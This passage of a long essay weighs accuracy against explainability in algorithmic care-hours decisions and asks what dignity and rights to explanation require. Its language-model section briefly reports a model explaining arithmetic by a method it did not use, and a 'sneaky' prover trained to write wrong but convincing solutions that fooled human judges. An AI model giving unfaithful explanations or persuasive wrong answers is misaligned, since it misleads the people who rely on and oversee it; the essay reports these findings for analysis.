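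*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows why interpreting a model can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A model in an earlier project had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true only because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Caruana and colleagues built a model that added up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus terms for some pairs of facts, so doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried.

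Office B could easily make the same mistake. If past applicants with devoted daughters received few hours, its model may learn that frail people with daughters need little care.

However, a model that looks interpretable to its designers may not help the people who use it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models for two public policy problems, using tasks such as anticipating a model's output or identifying its most important factor. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which counts against the second premise. But people did not understand the interpretable models any better than the black boxes, and more information about a model sometimes confused them. A short formula therefore doesn't guarantee that Ana will understand her result, and the office would have to test that too.

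### Recent results on tables of data

Both transparent and black-box models have improved since then. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several of them on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. XGBoost, one of the black boxes, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, much as Rotterdam's fraud model did. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, scored far below XGBoost on three of the datasets. On the worst of these, it scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974.

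But a decision tree scored 0.932 on that same dataset, so most of the apparent loss in performance from interpretability came from choosing the wrong interpretable model. The paper's own network, which its developers describe as fully interpretable, scored 0.955. Across all seven datasets, it scored slightly higher than XGBoost on one and lower on six, by 0.02 or less on five of those and by 0.064 on the other.

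It can be hard to know beforehand which interpretable model to choose. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a quantity, such as hours of care, a more recent relative of Caruana's approach and a method that searches for a formula to fit the data tended to do best. For sorting cases into classes, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which method to choose. Some of the simplest models also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results do not measure the gap in performance between these methods and black boxes. But the results suggest that a study with only one or two interpretable models may exaggerate that gap.

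The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from a new table of past cases without further training. Two recent methods are designed to keep most of these models' accuracy while making the last step readable.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that makes every prediction a weighted average of past results and shows the weights. On 55 datasets, its accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the foundation model it was based on. An office could use a similar method to show Ana which past applicants had counted most towards her result. She could probably make sense of a list of ten, but not of 5,000 with tiny weights. The method lets users control how many cases count, with some loss of accuracy.

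The other method goes further towards a separate rule for each person. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe how it works in three steps:

1. The software fits one simple weighted formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset.
2. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a second simple formula to the errors that the first one makes on them.
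3. It adds the two formulas together and uses the result to make the prediction.

A person can therefore see exactly how much each fact contributed to the score. Over 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model. It beat CatBoost, a well-known black-box model made of decision trees, in 266 of them.

This is strong evidence against the claim that close adaptation must be opaque, because every case has its own readable formula. But as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the contributions do not show how each fact affected the choice of similar cases or the weights in the formula. If Ana got two hours for her stairs while someone on the same staircase got one, they could both read their formulas but not find out why the formulas differed.

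The remaining gap is small but may still matter. An error rate 1.1 percentage points higher would mean 1,100 more mistakes among 100,000 applicants. Some of the people affected might have preferred the right number of hours from a machine nobody could explain. But benchmark tests don't count the mistakes that applicants could find and correct because they understood the decision. For tables of facts, the evidence suggests a modest trade-off that varies from one problem to another, and it does not show that a close fit requires opacity.

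### Language models

These results depend on somebody having already turned each applicant into a row of facts. The strongest argument for adaptation concerned facts that nobody had listed beforehand, such as those in Ana's letter. A simple model could search the letter for words like "stairs" and "fell", but it would miss the significance of "I no longer go down to the post box". A large language model would probably interpret that sentence correctly, but such a model has billions of parameters. Using only interpretable models is therefore likely to greatly reduce accuracy on free text.

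Researchers have made some progress in understanding how language models work internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. But when the researchers asked it how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

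So a language model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that does not describe how it got there. The researchers could see the difference only because they had full access to the model and specialised tools. Even then, they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Experts can discover something about how these models work, so the models are not completely opaque in principle. But a partial explanation of how a model does one short sum falls far short of explaining why Ana's letter led to eleven hours.

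Another approach is to train a model to write answers that people can check, whatever happens inside it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its written solutions became harder to check. People with limited time to check the solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

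This is probably the best experimental support for the second premise. The loss of legibility was a side effect of training the model to perform well, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model to play two roles, a helpful one that wrote correct solutions the verifier would accept and a sneaky one that wrote wrong solutions the verifier would accept anyway. After several rounds, people had become better at judging the helpful solutions. The model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, but the developers could choose how much accuracy to give up for legibility.

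There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to Ana. First, the training depended on school problems having known answers, and nobody has a known answer for how many hours of care she should get. Second, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the same methods might help an authority that wanted to save money produce convincing reasons for giving her too little care.

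Still, Ana can check some things without understanding the model. If the software's summary of her letter puts her on the first floor, she will see the mistake immediately. She may also be able to correct it, but that won't tell her how the model got from the right facts to a number.

### Rules kept secret to prevent gaming

Some offices hide their rules on purpose, because if everyone knows that a recent fall is worth three extra hours, a few applicants may invent a fall. Applicants can do this with a fixed table as easily as with a learned model, so adaptation is not the cause of the problem. But if good service did require secrecy, people would still be unable to understand the decisions, and the secrecy would conflict with their dignity.

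Rudin replies that if people can game a system, it is probably badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, the only way to improve it is to become a more reliable borrower, and the bank should welcome that. Some parts of home care are like this. Ana can't fake three flights of stairs, and nobody will move to a third-floor flat for an extra hour of help. A fall that nobody saw is easier to fake, but the office could ask for a doctor's note instead of hiding the rule.

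In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) also examine the office's motives. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. Here the principal is the public, and the agent is the authority or company that makes the decisions. Secrecy may prevent gaming, but it may also hide bias, carelessness or a wish to save money. They conclude that nobody should accept an agent's claims about gaming at face value.

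They propose looking at the pattern of a system's mistakes. Suppose two offices each get 10% of cases wrong. One gives too few hours in 5% of cases and too many in another 5%. The other gives too few in 9% and too many in 1%. The second office may have designed its model to protect its budget. Under the proposal, such a strong imbalance, or a large difference between social groups, would create a presumption that the office must disclose more, which it could try to rebut.

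Publishing these figures does not help anyone falsely report a fall, so the risk of gaming is no reason to keep them secret. However, the proposal requires someone to establish how many hours people actually needed. For home care, that would probably mean sending independent assessors to visit a sample of applicants.

Disclosure can also be partial. An office could describe its training data to the public and show the full rules only to an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg think that, with such options available, secrecy is justified much less often than people commonly assume. They add that people often overstate the technical opacity of learned models, because an office can reveal a good deal about even the most complex one. Ana might at least learn from a description of the training data whether anyone had recorded her neighbour's departure.

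### Explanations that expire

Some adaptive systems keep changing as new data come in, so explanations of them can go out of date. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months and replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. This problem does come from adaptation itself, and it affects simple models as well as complex ones.

Imagine that office B tells Ana in March that another hospital stay would have brought her up to fourteen hours. In June she goes into hospital and applies again. By then the office has retrained its model, and she gets twelve. The office's statement was true of the March model, but it misled her about what she would get in June.

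The office can still explain the March decision if it has kept the March model and Ana's data, because it can run the model on that data again. Wood and Rebera warn that some systems may be able to rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can be sure afterwards what code was in use. An office could avoid most of this difficulty by saving a copy of each version before using it. It would then know which model produced Ana's result, although it might still not understand that model.

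Predicting future decisions is harder. Income tax rates change too, but the government announces the new rates and normally keeps them for a year, so people can plan. If the amounts in a care formula changed every night, Ana could read the whole formula each morning and still not know what to expect next week.

An office could retrain its model once a year and publish what had changed. The model would then be up to a year out of date, which would matter little if people's need for care changes slowly. It would matter more for a bank detecting card fraud, because thieves can change their methods within days.

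## What dignity demands of a decision

The argument's third premise is that dignity requires people to be able to understand the decisions that shape their lives. Whether this is true depends on what dignity is, which philosophers and lawyers disagree about. On some accounts, an office can harm Ana's dignity even if it gives her all the help she needs, while on others the help is what matters.

An office cannot remove Ana's dignity, but it can fail to treat her as her dignity requires. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, separates a status from the demand that others honour it. A free man enslaved by mistake, for example, is still legally free while he is in chains, and that is why he has a complaint. This distinction answers the kind of objection raised by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that people who write about dignity contradict themselves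 by holding both that slavery takes a person's dignity away and that nothing can.

### Four decisions about Ana

Suppose that fourteen hours of care a week is the right amount for Ana. Here are four ways an office might decide:

1. The decision is correct but inexplicable. Office B's learned model returns fourteen hours, and nobody can say why.
2. The decision is explained but wrong. The office grants eleven hours and tells her honestly that it took off three because a neighbour does her shopping. The neighbour has moved away.
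3. A human decides on a whim. An official takes a liking to Ana, who reminds her of an aunt, and writes down fourteen hours without thinking about what Ana needs.
4. The decision is correct and explained, but crude. A published rule grants fourteen hours to everyone over 75 who lives alone, and it ignores Ana's heart, her fall and her stairs.

Ana gets the right number of hours in every case but the second. Any objection to the other three has to be about how the office reached the number.

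### Worth beyond price

The best-known definition of dignity comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and it has dignity if nothing can. An authority can replace one hour of Ana's care with another hour, or with money, but it cannot make up for neglecting Ana by looking after somebody else. Kant bases this worth on autonomy, the ability to live under moral laws that one gives oneself. Today, autonomy usually means, more broadly, a person's capacity to direct their life by their own aims and reasons.

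Kant concludes that people must always treat a person as an end, "never as means only". The word "only" means that Ana can use her carer to get washed, and the carer can use Ana to earn a wage, because each can agree to the arrangement for her own purposes. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan knowing he never will. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the trick works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

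By this test, Ana need not be injured by getting fourteen hours that nobody can explain. She could agree to let a machine that nobody understands set her hours, as patients agree to take drugs that doctors only partly understand. But the office would have to tell her it was using such a machine and be truthful about its purpose. If it claimed to measure need but had secretly tuned the model to save money, Ana would be in the lender's position.

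The mistake about the neighbour, if it is honest, is not a way of using Ana either. The whim is worse, even though Ana benefits, because the official is handing out public care to please herself, and the applicants she dislikes could hardly agree to that. The crude rule seems acceptable because Ana could endorse it for the sake of a quick and predictable service. It gives her the same hours as thousands of other people, but that does not make her replaceable in Kant's sense.

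Waldron thinks that "dignity" is a misleading word for worth beyond price. Kant's German word, *Würde*, is closer to "worth". People protect or treasure something of great worth, whereas they respect and defer to someone of high rank. An office that treasured Ana might keep her warm and well fed without listening to her. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, instead reads Kant as describing a status. On his reading, humanity has dignity because it places someone among those for whom any acceptable principle of action must be able to hold. If Bader is right, the two views are closer than they appear. Waldron also accepts that Kant's later writings treat dignity as a rank.

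### A high rank for everyone

Dignity once belonged to particular offices and titles. Kings, bishops and holders of doctorates each had rights that other people lacked. Waldron argues that modern societies kept this high rank and extended it to everybody. He borrows the philosopher Gregory Vlastos's comparison of modern society to a caste system with only one, very high caste.

In 1606, for example, officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London over an alleged debt of £1,000 and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. A court ruled the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity as a countess. Creditors could have a commoner arrested for debt, but a countess was presumed to have enough land for them to take instead. Today the law gives everyone the same protection from imprisonment for debt.

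Legal procedure gives people much of this rank. A court hears both sides, lets them present evidence, and has to respond to their arguments when it explains its decision. Waldron contrasts this with deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because a person has her own view of how a rule applies to her. If she argues badly or doesn't know the law, a lawyer can speak for her.

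On this account, the inexplicable decision fails. Ana does not object to fourteen hours this year, but if next year's model cuts three of them, nobody will be able to answer her arguments. The explained mistake may be easier to forgive, provided she can tell the office about the neighbour and get a proper reply. The whim fails because nothing Ana could say about her needs would have changed it. Her best tactic would be to charm the official, much as the tenant Anoup had to beg his landlord. The crude rule passes if she can argue that she should be an exception or that the rule is a bad one.

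The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller connected dignity more directly with understanding. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he set out eight principles of good lawmaking, including that laws be general, clear and reasonably stable and apply only to future conduct. *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”* excerpts his argument that these principles are moral and not just practical. Fuller argued that anyone who governs people by rules assumes that they are, or can become, responsible agents who can understand rules, follow them and answer for breaking them. Judging people by a secret or retroactive law treats that ability as unimportant, so he called every departure from the principles "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent".

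Waldron adds that law, unlike a cattle prod, relies on people to apply it to themselves. A motorist who knows the speed limit can slow down without waiting for an order, but if the car displayed a different personal limit every minute, the motorist could only obey each command as it appeared.

Fuller was writing about rules that people have to obey, and Ana cannot break a rule about care hours, so his argument applies less directly to her. But she does plan by such rules, for instance when she decides whether she can afford to stay in her flat. If the model or a whim decides her hours, she has no rule to plan by. The crude rule is very good for planning, since she can work out her hours before she applies. Another of Fuller's principles is that officials must follow the rules they have announced. The mistake about the neighbour breaks that principle, but Ana can catch it because she knows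 the rule.

### Respect, and a life worth living

In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes to explain how everyone can deserve equal respect even though people respect some more than others. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, and people can earn more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving someone's standing as a person its proper weight when deciding how to act towards them. For example, a judge who despises a defendant must still give him a fair hearing.

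Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, distinguishes hierarchical respect from egalitarian respect. He argues that hierarchical respect is more fundamental and that Enlightenment thinkers, especially Kant, gave respect its egalitarian meaning. That history fits the idea that equal dignity grew out of rank.

Recognition respect required the official who likes Ana to take her claim seriously whether she liked her or not. An honest mistake can be compatible with recognition respect, because careful people make mistakes too. The inexplicable decision is harder to judge. The managers who chose the model may have thought hard about what they owed applicants and concluded that accuracy mattered most. But in Darwall's later work, as Waldron describes it, respect depends on the demands people can make of one another. If Ana demands a reason and nobody has one, the office seems to fail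 her. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, also draws on Darwall to argue that some decisions need a human decision-maker.

Whether the crude rule respects people's dignity depends largely on why the office ignores the stairs. It may have decided that individual visits would delay everyone's care by months, or it may have thought that old people were not worth the trouble of a visit.

According to Susienka, Martha Nussbaum thinks that a life worthy of human dignity is one in which a person can develop the central capabilities needed to flourish. For Ana, these might include eating properly, getting down the stairs and seeing other people. On this view, the explained mistake is the worst of the four decisions, because three missing hours could leave her without food in the house or confine her to the flat. The other three decisions give her what she needs, although she can't count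 on the official's affection to last. An inexplicable system might still do harm if its results changed so unpredictably that she could not plan her life.

### Where the accounts disagree

None of these philosophers considered Ana's case, so the table applies their accounts to it. "Yes" means that the decision respects her dignity.

| Account | Correct but inexplicable | Explained but wrong | Human whim | Correct, explained, crude |
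|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never merely a means (Kant) | Yes, if the office is open about its method and purpose | Yes, if the mistake is honest | No | Yes |
| High rank for all (Waldron) | No | Only if she can get a reply to her objection | No | Only if she can argue against the rule |
| Rules people can know (Fuller) | No | No, but she can detect the mistake | No | Yes |
| Recognition respect (Darwall) | Disputed | Yes, if the office took care | No | Depends on why it ignores her situation |
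| A flourishing life (Nussbaum) | Yes | No, if the missing hours matter | Yes, while it lasts | Yes |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the whim. Four of the five rule it out, even though a human made the decision and Ana got the right number of hours. Nussbaum's account permits both the whim and the inexplicable model because Ana can live well on fourteen hours.

The sharpest disagreement is over the first two decisions. If Ana had to choose between fourteen hours without reasons and eleven hours with reasons, she might sensibly take the fourteen. Three more hours of help matter a great deal to someone who can't always manage the stairs, and people who argue that she should understand the decision should not dismiss them. However, the choice is artificially easy because the example stipulates that fourteen is right. In a real office nobody would know that for certain, and Ana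 would have to decide whether to trust the number.

### Whether dignity adds anything to autonomy

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial called *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* in the British Medical Journal. According to Waldron, she argued that respect for autonomy can do anything useful that dignity is supposed to do. If office B wrongs Ana by giving her a number without reasons, the wrong might simply be that she can't plan around the number or challenge it. Appealing to her dignity would then make the complaint sound more serious but give no further reason for it.

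Waldron responds that Macklin and Pinker dislike the word "dignity" because Catholic opponents of abortion and stem-cell research use it. He may be right about their motives, but that does not refute their argument.

The sceptics have better evidence from the Supreme Court of Canada. In 1999 it held that the constitutional ban on discrimination existed to prevent violations of human dignity. In 2008 it stopped using dignity as the test because the notion was abstract, subjective and hard to apply, and had become an extra burden on people who claimed unequal treatment. Zhao and Ren (2025), in *The Alignment of Values*, answer the charge of vagueness by saying that dignity helps to define what it means to be human and lets people discuss the limits of human authority. But a concept that helps people discuss those limits can still be a poor test for deciding a case.

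A better reply to Macklin is that a lack of respect for autonomy doesn't explain what is wrong in some cases. When the official grants Ana's request on a whim, she gets exactly what she asked for and is free to live as she likes, but something is still wrong because the official treated her need as irrelevant. Another case is a woman with advanced dementia who can no longer direct her own life. If her carers wash her with the door open and joke about her body, they don't frustrate any plan of hers, but they treat her as less than a person.

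Such cases are also difficult for an account of dignity as rank, because many of the rights it describes are rights to do things, such as argue and give evidence. Waldron borrows an answer from John Locke, who wrote that children are not born in a full state of equality but are born to it. They resemble the heir to a title, who has a claim to the rank before being able to use it. This works well for infants but less well for the woman with dementia, who will not grow into the rank. She is more like a duchess who keeps her title after becoming too ill to attend court.

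Macklin could say that equality, privacy and kindness cover these cases without the word "dignity". She may be right about the word, but then respect for autonomy alone is not enough. In Ana's case, we would still have to ask whether any of these values requires the office to make its decisions understandable.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

Most of the accounts are fairly favourable to the crude rule. But Susienka says that a person deserves "a judgment about my case" rather than a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. If that is right, dignity is also a reason for adaptation.

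This argument is serious because the crude rule shares a fault with the whim. Most accounts condemn the whim, even though it produced fourteen hours, because Ana's actual need had no influence on the result. The crude rule ignores most of what makes up that need, and would have given her the same fourteen hours if she had been fit enough to run marathons and lived in a ground-floor flat. Getting the right number by luck seems no more acceptable from a rule than from an official. Anyone who takes Ana seriously as a person should look at her actual circumstances, and an authority with millions of applicants may be able to do that only with an adaptive system. Dignity would then be on both sides of the supposed conflict, since Ana has a complaint if nobody can explain her hours and also if nobody looked at her situation.

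The comparison is imperfect because the authority can defend its rule by saying that people over 75 who live alone usually need a lot of help, while the official has no comparable defence. Waldron also distinguishes between two sorts of legal category. Some laws, such as those of apartheid South Africa, divided people for life into different kinds of person, and equal dignity forbids that. Other categories, such as bankruptcy, describe a condition that anyone might fall into. Being over 75 and living alone is clearly of the second sort, so the rule does not give Ana a lower rank.

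Another objection is that an adaptive system would still not treat Ana as an individual. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, points out that what AI researchers call a prediction about a person is made without examining her. The system assigns her to a category or score built from data about others, often from a group that does not include her. Suppose the authority keeps splitting its category, first by stairs, then by weak hearts and so on, until Ana is the only person in her group. The model then has no past case exactly like hers and has to estimate her hours from people in similar groups, so it is still sorting her, though much more finely.

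This is a good objection to advertising such a system as personal attention, but it is easily taken too far. Susienka's claim that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability is too strong. A doctor who prescribes Ana a heart drug relies on trials with other patients, and the results are good evidence about what the drug will do for her. An official at her kitchen table also generalises when she reasons that people who have fallen once often fall again. If learning from other people's cases injured dignity, nobody could decide anything about Ana's future without injuring her dignity.

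It seems more useful to ask what evidence the office relies on. In one of Orwat's examples, an employer could directly test a pilot's ability to fly an aircraft, or use the pilot's age as a substitute because age is easier to find out. In home care, the office could get direct evidence about Ana by watching her climb the stairs, instead of relying on her postcode, which is mainly evidence about her neighbours. A reasonable version of the claim to individual treatment would require the office to use direct evidence when it can get it at an acceptable cost, and to consider any relevant fact that Ana puts forward.

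That version supports some adaptation, but it does not particularly favour office B, whose model cannot use any information outside its fields. A published formula that an official can adjust would meet it better.

Dignity can also be a reason not to look too closely at people. Orwat cites a 1969 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not compulsorily catalogue people's entire personality, applying its doctrine that nobody may become a mere object of the state. Ana might prefer a rule based only on her age and whether she lives alone to a system that processes her medical history and letters. Crude rules are also easier to argue about, since everyone can see an age limit and ask whether it makes sense.

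### What is left of the third premise

Dignity cannot require every person to understand the decisions made about them. If it did, no office could make a dignified decision about a woman with advanced dementia, who is among the people who most need others to respect their dignity. Any requirement of understanding must therefore either allow someone else to understand on a person's behalf or apply only to people who are able to understand.

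Fuller's account comes closest to requiring that Ana herself understand the decision. Responsible agents must be able to know the rules they live under, so the rules have to be public and clear enough to follow. But the account does not require Ana to have read the rules or to know how a computer worked out the total. It is also more convincing for rules she must obey or plan by than for a single grant of care.

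The accounts based on rank, respect and ends require less. For Waldron, somebody has to give reasons that respond to Ana's arguments, but her lawyer can receive them and argue back. Recognition respect, at least in Darwall's later version, requires somebody to be able to answer her when she makes a claim. Kant's test requires the office to be honest about how it decides and what it is trying to achieve, so that she could agree to it, but the method itself doesn't have to be intelligible. Nussbaum's account requires understanding or reasons only where Ana needs them to live well.

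None of this requires anyone to explain how 500 decision trees produced the number fourteen. Even when the model is opaque, an assessor could visit Ana and justify fourteen hours by pointing to her heart, her fall and her stairs. Those would be reasons why fourteen hours is right, though not the causes that made the model return that number. This might be enough under the accounts that require only reasons somebody could give, provided that the assessor would change the number if the reasons did not support it. If the assessor's job was to write a plausible letter for whatever number the model returned, Ana could understand every word of it and still have no way to influence the decision.

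## Why people should be able to understand decisions about them

An office might owe someone an explanation of a decision even if their dignity does not require one. Several philosophers argue for this on the grounds that people who understand a decision can correct a mistake, plan for next year or judge whether the office deserves their trust. They need different information for each of these.

### Causes and reasons

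When Ana asks "Why eleven hours?", she may want a causal explanation of what produced the number. The office might answer that her file shows a neighbour who does her shopping, and that without this entry the model would have returned fourteen hours. She may also want a justification, a reason why eleven hours is the right amount. The office might then say that it pays only for help that nobody else gives, and that her neighbour already gives three hours of help.

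A decision can have an accurate explanation but a poor justification, or the reverse. Suppose Ana's postcode lowered her result because past applicants from her street happened to get few hours. The office could report this truthfully, but it would be no reason to give her less help. Or an official's letter might give excellent reasons that had no influence on the result. A justification also has to start from true facts, so it can't assume that Ana's neighbour still lives nearby, because the neighbour has moved away.

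### Speaking up before and after a decision

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to evaluate schoolteachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares such cases with that of Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge.

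Vredenburgh takes an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit has to

1. protect an important interest that many people share and that is under threat,
2. protect it better than the alternatives would, and
3. cost nobody so much that they could reasonably reject it.

The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules, adapt their behaviour to them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness after a decision. This matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid, such as Ana's local authority, and whose officials have more power and knowledge than the people they deal with.

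What she needs to know depends on when she speaks up. If the authority consults the public about leaving housing out of its points table, she needs to know the main justification for doing so, which is to treat people with the same difficulty alike. She can then reply that the same difficulty creates a greater need on the third floor. Before she applies, she needs causal information about what generally affects the result, for instance that a fall counts only with a doctor's note. After the decision, she needs both the rule and the office's grounds for applying it to her. The office would have to tell her that it subtracts hours for unpaid help and believes a neighbour gives her some.

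Evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough for Ana, even if an auditor could supply it more cheaply. Vredenburgh gives the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants would not have known how to interpret a red score. Similarly, Ana might learn that her postcode had lowered her hours and assume there was a good reason.

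The hardest condition to meet is keeping the cost of explanations reasonable. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, but only experts can follow a full one. An office would need a lot of data and staff to tailor an explanation to each person. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, along with experts who help people use it for free.

An Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts shows that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes with only a general description of how it works. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the algorithm divided the year's income evenly across all fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. It could then issue a debt notice for benefits the person had properly claimed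 while earning nothing. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct such mistakes without knowing how the software had processed their own cases.

The Australian error was in the rule, but Ana's is in an entry in her file, and she could not find it from any general description of office B's model. She would need to see the data as well. An expert might think to ask for it, which is one reason the free help matters. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could phone to find out which paper or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many applicants can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as a run of low awards on one street.

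A simple description of a complex system may still be wrong about some people, which is Rudin's problem with post hoc explanations. Vredenburgh's answer depends on what the system distributes. If the stakes are high and it distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to meet its requirements. If it distributes benefits that nobody is entitled to, a more abstract description may be enough. Home care is an entitlement in many countries, so office B might have to give up its model.

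### Steering a life

That argument depends mostly on mistakes and unfairness. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, asks what would be wrong with an opaque system that was accurate and fair. He imagines GOV-1, which uses a questionnaire to select people for all government jobs. No team of humans or machines chooses better, and a rejected applicant can have the case reconsidered by other means. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for high grades or spend a year abroad, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union for an extra mathematics course. She also can't weigh the job against raising a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to give up for it.

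Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its results. He uses an account of causation on which a fact explains a result if changing that fact, with the other causes held fixed, would change the result or its probability. So if GOV-1 is opaque to the student, she does not know what to change to get a different result, and making the system more accurate would not help her. Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for an outcome when they had no idea how to bring it about.

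Ana can change less about her situation than a student can, because she cannot undo her fall or shorten the stairs. But a rule like the care formula described earlier would help her with the choices she does have. She could work out from its list of extra hours that she would lose three hours of care a week if she moved to a ground-floor flat, and two if she accepted a new neighbour's offer to shop for her. If a fall counts as recent for only a year, she would also know that she will lose three hours next winter, and could start saving for private help.

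Ana doesn't need a justification for a rule to plan around it. Counting a fall for exactly twelve months may be arbitrary, but she could still plan if she knew what would change her hours and by how much, and if the office kept the rule the same long enough for her plans to work.

Many true causal explanations would not help a job applicant, such as which of a model's 500 decision trees lowered her score. Vaassen wants people to know the connections that hold across most of the situations in which a system will operate. He imagines a system in which a Twitter name without numerals raises the chance of getting a job by 0.02% for white women with foreign law degrees and has no effect for anyone else. Nobody needs to know that, but an applicant should know if the system almost never selects people without a university degree.

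Software can look for such connections without examining the model's inner workings, much as the Lighthouse journalists tested the effect of gender in Rotterdam. Some methods then recommend the smallest change that would have altered the result, but people differ in what they find easy: moving to another postcode may be simpler for one person than finding a better-paid job, and impossible for another. Vaassen therefore thinks people need several realistic options, but he leaves open whether anyone can provide them in practice.

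The fewer things a person can change or plan for, the weaker the argument. Uncertainty about the future is also not a wrong in itself, since nobody can tell Ana whether she will fall again. GOV-1 is different because a government chose it. If another system would select almost as well and let students know what to work towards, the government has made their lives harder to plan in exchange for a small gain. If the other system would choose much worse officials, the students' complaint must be weighed against the interests of everyone those officials serve.

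### Trusting an office with personal data

In August 2019, David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple, each applied for the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs later said it did not make decisions based on gender. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge argue that a firm owes such a customer an explanation. They base this duty on her consent to the use of her data.

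People who give informed consent agree to something specific that has been explained to them in advance. A firm with a learning system cannot explain everything in advance, because the system adapts to new data and the firm may find new uses for the data it has collected. Kim and Routledge conclude that when such a firm asks for consent, it is also inviting people to trust it on matters it can't yet describe. People can reasonably give that trust only if they have evidence that the firm will answer for what it does, such as its readiness to explain itself afterwards.

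They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A firm owes a remedial explanation to anyone it has harmed or wronged, so that they can find out what needs putting right and who should do it. A genuine apology also includes an explanation of what happened. A firm owes an updating explanation to everyone whose data it uses, whether or not anything has gone wrong, because people should adjust their trust as they learn more, and they may want to withdraw. This would include people whose data only helped to train a model, so Office B would owe some explanation to the thousands of past applicants it learned from, as well as to Ana.

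Kim and Routledge also show what an explanation could contain when the model is a weighted sum,

y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each x is a fact about the person and each β is the weight that the model gives to that fact. To make the weights comparable, the software first converts each fact into a number of standard deviations above or below the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people vary.) Suppose that office B used a model of this kind, that an average applicant got ten hours, and that only three facts mattered:

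| Fact | Weight | Ana's value | Effect on her hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of heart condition | 2.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Unpaid help from other people | −1.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Flights of stairs without a lift | 0.6 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

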